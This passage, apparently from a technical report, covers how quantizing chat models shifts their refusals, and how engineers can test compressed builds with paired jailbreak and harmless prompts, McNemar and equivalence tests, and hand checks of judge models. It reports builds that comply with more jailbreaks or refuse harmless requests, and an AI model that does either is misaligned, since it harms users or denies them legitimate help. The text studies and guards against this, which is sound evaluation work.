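| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

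Unsafe replies fell sharply in every model, but Mistral-7B refused about twice as many harmless requests. Removing 3% of the weights saves almost no memory, so the method is more useful for changing behaviour than for compression. The results still show that a score built from safe and unsafe replies can find weights that affect refusals. They also show that testing with only harmful prompts would have missed much of the method's downside.

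The flip rate also misses new refusals of safe prompts. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts, while its refusals of safe ones rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A scan that counts only lost refusals may favour layers whose rounding makes the model refuse everything. It could also add the share of safe prompts that only the compressed copy refuses.

Using the original model as a teacher, as Q-resafe does, may also restore that model's over-refusal. Over-refusal returned in the Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed with safety examples, after both 1 million and 4.48 million training tokens.

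### Mixing safety data with ordinary text

Scoring weights only on harmful requests may protect a narrow set of behaviours at the expense of others. Experiments with mathematics data provide some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues calibrated LLaMA-3-8B on different mixtures of Wikipedia text and GSM8K math problems. After quantization, its average accuracy was 68.3% with GSM8K alone and 68.9% with an even mixture. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best mixture was about three-quarters Wikipedia.

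Their explanation is that when all the calibration texts are alike, a few patterns dominate GPTQ's matrix $X^\top X$, and the method allows large errors in the rest. In layers important for reasoning, calibrating on mathematics alone reduced the effective number of patterns from 6 to 3. Refusals may be even less varied than mathematical text, since many begin with the same few words. However, the difference of 0.6 points is small, and nobody has shown that the best mixture for mathematics is also the best for safety.

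Wang and colleagues also propose choosing the mixture automatically by picking the one whose activation sizes across layers best match those of the target task. In their measurements, the match keeps improving as the share of task data rises, so following this rule would mean using mathematics alone, which gave the lower accuracy. Testing builds made with a few different mixtures is safer. For a chat model, the mixture could include harmful requests with refusals, harmless requests that resemble them with helpful answers, and ordinary text. The test prompts should come from a different dataset, so that the result doesn't depend on one benchmark's wording.

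## Testing a compressed build before it is used

No importance score, even one that includes safety data, reliably predicts how a build's refusals will change. Before using a build, an engineer therefore has to compare it with the original:

1. Fix the exact build, and write down the largest change in behaviour that would be acceptable.
2. Measure perplexity, and reject the build if it is clearly broken.
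3. Send the same harmful and harmless prompts to the build and to the original.
4. Send them to an 8-bit build as well, to see how many answers change through noise.
5. Grade all the replies in the same way, and have people check a sample.
6. Accept or reject the build by the limit from step 1.

### Fixing the build and rejecting broken ones

A test result applies to one file, run with particular software and settings. The file's label is not enough to identify it. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B used 11–40% more bits per weight than their labels implied. The same file can also compute at different precisions in different software. The date can affect results too, because Llama's chat template inserts it into the prompt, so Kaya fixed the date for all runs.

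Measuring perplexity is still useful here because it exposes broken builds with little effort, before anyone has to grade a reply. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B raised the loss on the original model's own replies by 9.3 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000. An AWQ copy with the same bits per weight raised the loss by only 0.08 nats.

This check is a poor test of refusals, as Kaya's Llama build with half the rounding error showed. It can also miss other faults. An MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to end its turn and wrote the user's next message itself. Its perplexity had risen by about 30%, which an engineer might attribute to ordinary 4-bit damage. The fault appeared in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, so someone reading 30 of those replies would have had a 96% chance of seeing it.

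### Comparing the builds prompt by prompt

Kaya sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit build. Each prompt gives a pair of outcomes:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

Compliance fell by (54 − 13)/400, or 10.3 percentage points. McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It ignores the 333 prompts on which the builds agreed, because they don't favour either build. If both builds were equally likely to comply, each of the other 67 prompts could have gone either way, like a coin toss. With $b = 54$ and $c = 13$, the test statistic is

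$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{41}{\sqrt{67}} = 5.01.$$

Chance alone produces a value beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of a split at least this uneven:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{13}\binom{67}{k}\frac{1}{2^{67}} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-7}.$$

Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a $z$ of only 2.98. Pairing the replies by prompt makes the test more sensitive because some prompts are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer from either build, and comparing the builds on each prompt removes that variation.

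The versions of the test can disagree when few outcomes change. For a split of 16 to 6, the formula for $z$ gives a p-value of 0.033 and the exact version gives 0.053. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommended the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.035. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined.

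*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test to check for lower accuracy, and detected a drop of just 0.79%. A two-sided test suits refusals better because a build that refuses more often can also be a problem.

Testing several builds raises the chance of a false alarm. In one set of four comparisons, Kaya found that an 8-bit Llama build complied with prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the original, with a p-value of 0.027. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, which raised this one to 0.11, so the difference was not significant.

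### How many answers change through noise

A single changed answer is weak evidence that compression has damaged a model. Kaya's 8-bit builds had almost the same loss as the originals, but when the start of the reply was forced, only 7–35% of their replies matched the original's token for token.

| Model | Labels changed by the 8-bit build | Change in harmful replies, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 |
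| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 |

None of these changes in the rate was significant. When Kaya reran the unquantized Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts, every reply was identical, so the software had not caused the differences. A very small rounding error can change an early word, and the rest of the reply may then change in either direction.

The 4-bit Llama build changed the label on 104 of the 562 forced-start prompts, with 52 replies becoming harmful and 52 no longer harmful. A list of only the new harmful replies would therefore look misleadingly alarming. Xu and colleagues' flip rate counts only lost refusals, so noise alone can raise it above zero. It also needs to be compared with the flip rate of an 8-bit build.

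On servers that process prompts in batches, even the original model may give different replies when rerun. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts models, reports that the share of harmful replies changed by up to 2.75 points across four reruns of the original models with the prompts in a different order. An engineer testing an 8-bit build on such a server should therefore rerun the original too.

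### Grading harmless requests too

The fall in Llama's compliance would have looked like an improvement if Kaya had tested only harmful prompts. The next table shows, in percentage points, how 4-bit quantization changed the results. The harmless requests were written in the style of jailbreaks.

| Model | Compliance with jailbreaks | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −1.0 |
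| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Llama refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and Qwen3-4B refused fewer of both. Neither build seems to have become better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for Llama's fall in compliance, because the tests on harmless requests were exploratory and Qwen3-4B's rise in compliance was not significant.

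### Setting the threshold and the number of prompts

A small test can miss a large effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a build is unchanged. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) recommends an equivalence test instead. The engineer chooses a margin $m$ beforehand and accepts the build only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-m$ and $+m$. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

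Kaya used a margin of 5 points. With a forced start, the judge model's labels for Llama gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which meets the standard because it rules out a change of 5 points. Human labels covered fewer replies and gave an interval from −9.1 to +10.7, which does not rule out a change that large. Neither set of labels showed a significant change.

The number of prompts depends on the margin and on $d$, the share of prompts whose label changes:

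$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{m}\right)^2 d.$$

Under this formula, a build with no real change has an 80% chance of passing, and one that has changed by the full margin has at most a 5% chance. Singh's version uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which lets an unchanged build pass only about 60% of the time, because the interval has to clear both ends of the margin and 0.842 is the right value for clearing only one. Singh developed the method for accuracy on question sets, but the arithmetic works for any yes-or-no label.

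| Labels that change | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 172 | 476 | 1,071 |
| 10% | 343 | 952 | 2,142 |
| 18% | 617 | 1,714 | 3,856 |

These are minimum figures because they assume the true change is zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a separate formula for how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a chosen size.

Kaya's experiments show that a small test can be misleading. One 16-bit model contained the same rounding errors as the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, so the two should have behaved almost identically. On 150 prompts, harmful replies rose by 0.7 points in the 16-bit model and by 4.7 points in the 4-bit build. On all 562 prompts, the increases were 4.8 and 6.2 points.

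Giving more harmful answers and refusing more harmless requests cause different problems, so an engineer may prefer a separate limit for each. If neither rate may rise by more than 5 points, Kaya's 4-bit Llama fails because its refusal rate on harmless requests rises by more than that.

The engineer should also not count a result as evidence if it was the reason for choosing the test. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, the compliance rate of Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build was 10.0 percentage points higher than the original's. On 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points.

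A build may also produce no harmful replies in testing. If each reply has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so a build that passes all 300 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The corresponding rate is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker can write different ones.

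Rewording 30 requests ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

### Screening builds by how they word refusals

Kadadekar proposes a quick way to decide which builds most need a safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index measures how far a build's refusals have drifted from the original's usual wording, using four features:

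- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings (their entropy)
- the average length of a refusal

The index scales the size of each change to a number $\phi_i$ between 0 and 1 and adds them up:

$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i.$$

A feature gets a larger weight $w_i$ if it correlated more strongly with lost refusals in Kadadekar's data. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. Its share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

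The index flagged all ten dangerous model-format pairs, counting one that narrowly missed the original definition. It also flagged 12 others and placed the remaining 23 of the 45 compressed builds in the low-risk group. The number of different openings alone identified nine of the ten dangerous pairs.

Kadadekar set the index's weights and cutoffs on the same 45 builds used to test it. The index still caught all ten when Kadadekar recalculated the weights for each build with that build left out, but the features and cutoffs stayed the same. Even without this overlap, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of only 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for a new judge, for models with 13 billion or more parameters, and for conversations with several turns or in other languages.

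The index can also fail when a model stops refusing. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two chat models, one of which had refused none of 100 requests. With no refusals to measure, the score was 0, which counts as low risk, although the software flagged the missing data. The index saves little work, because an engineer must first collect replies to harmful prompts and identify the refusals, which are then easy to count.

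### Checking the grader

A judge model's errors can distort the comparison even when the same judge grades both builds. Kaya's judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies harmful, while human labels marked 38.3% as harmful. Many replies began like a refusal, then started to comply, and reached the 128-token limit before giving much harmful detail. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit but only 12.9% of the others. Allowing longer replies would probably reduce this problem.

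People can check the judge's grades by labelling only some of the replies. For each model, Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge had graded differently, plus 25 random pairs that it had called harmful and 25 that it had called harmless. The labelling page hid which build had produced each reply, and Kaya then weighted the results to represent all the prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, this meant labelling 151 pairs instead of 562. Kaya labelled alone, so a second labeller would have been a useful check. In the *SafeStart* study, two people labelled 587 replies without knowing which condition had produced them, and agreed on 97.3%.

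The engineer should also set the grading rules before the test. When Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers from a model's text, the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Open-ended answers and other languages

A build can pass all the usual safety checks and still give biased answers to ordinary questions. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (August 2026), Ferrara gives the example of a landlord who asks about late rent and mentions that some tenants are students and others are middle-aged. The landlord doesn't ask for a generalisation about either group, but a model may make one.

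The paper *QuantiBias* tested builds of Qwen3.6-27B with such questions in eight languages. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family, checked the answers for stereotypes. The table gives percentages.

| Measured bits per weight | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Unbiased answer chosen on BBQ | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
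| Stereotype in open answer, independent judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotype in open answer, Qwen judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

Ferrara concludes that a quantized model can pass every check and still reach users "markedly more biased". The table doesn't support the word "more", because it has no open-ended result for the 16-bit model, which may have produced just as many stereotypes. The figures do show that refusal tests and multiple-choice questions can miss stereotypes that are common in open-ended answers.

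Ferrara acknowledges that the link between stereotyping and the degree of compression is uncertain. Stereotyping increased at each step down in precision in the Qwen judge's ratings, but hardly changed between 2.8 and 1.1 bits in the independent judge's. On a second set of open-ended prompts, both judges' ratings showed a clear rise as precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, with the independent judge's rate going from 13.5% to 23.0%. Stereotyping did not clearly change between 8-bit and 2-bit builds across five other model families. Ferrara estimates that settling the question for each family would take several hundred to over 1,000 paired prompts per build.

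The choice of judge had a larger effect than the number of bits. In a smaller test, two independent judges agreed on 85% of answers, while the Qwen judge's ratings were uncorrelated with those of either judge. An engineer should therefore use a judge from a different family than the model and check the judge's labels by hand.

Stereotypes appeared in all eight languages. According to the independent judge, they became more common at lower precision in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. The questions differed between languages, so this doesn't show that some languages are more vulnerable. But Al Hakim and colleagues' results for Korean and Arabic showed that testing in English is not enough for a build with users in other languages.

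The test should also use the same reasoning setting that the build's users will use. As measured by the Qwen judge, letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B but made little difference in Gemma-4-31B.
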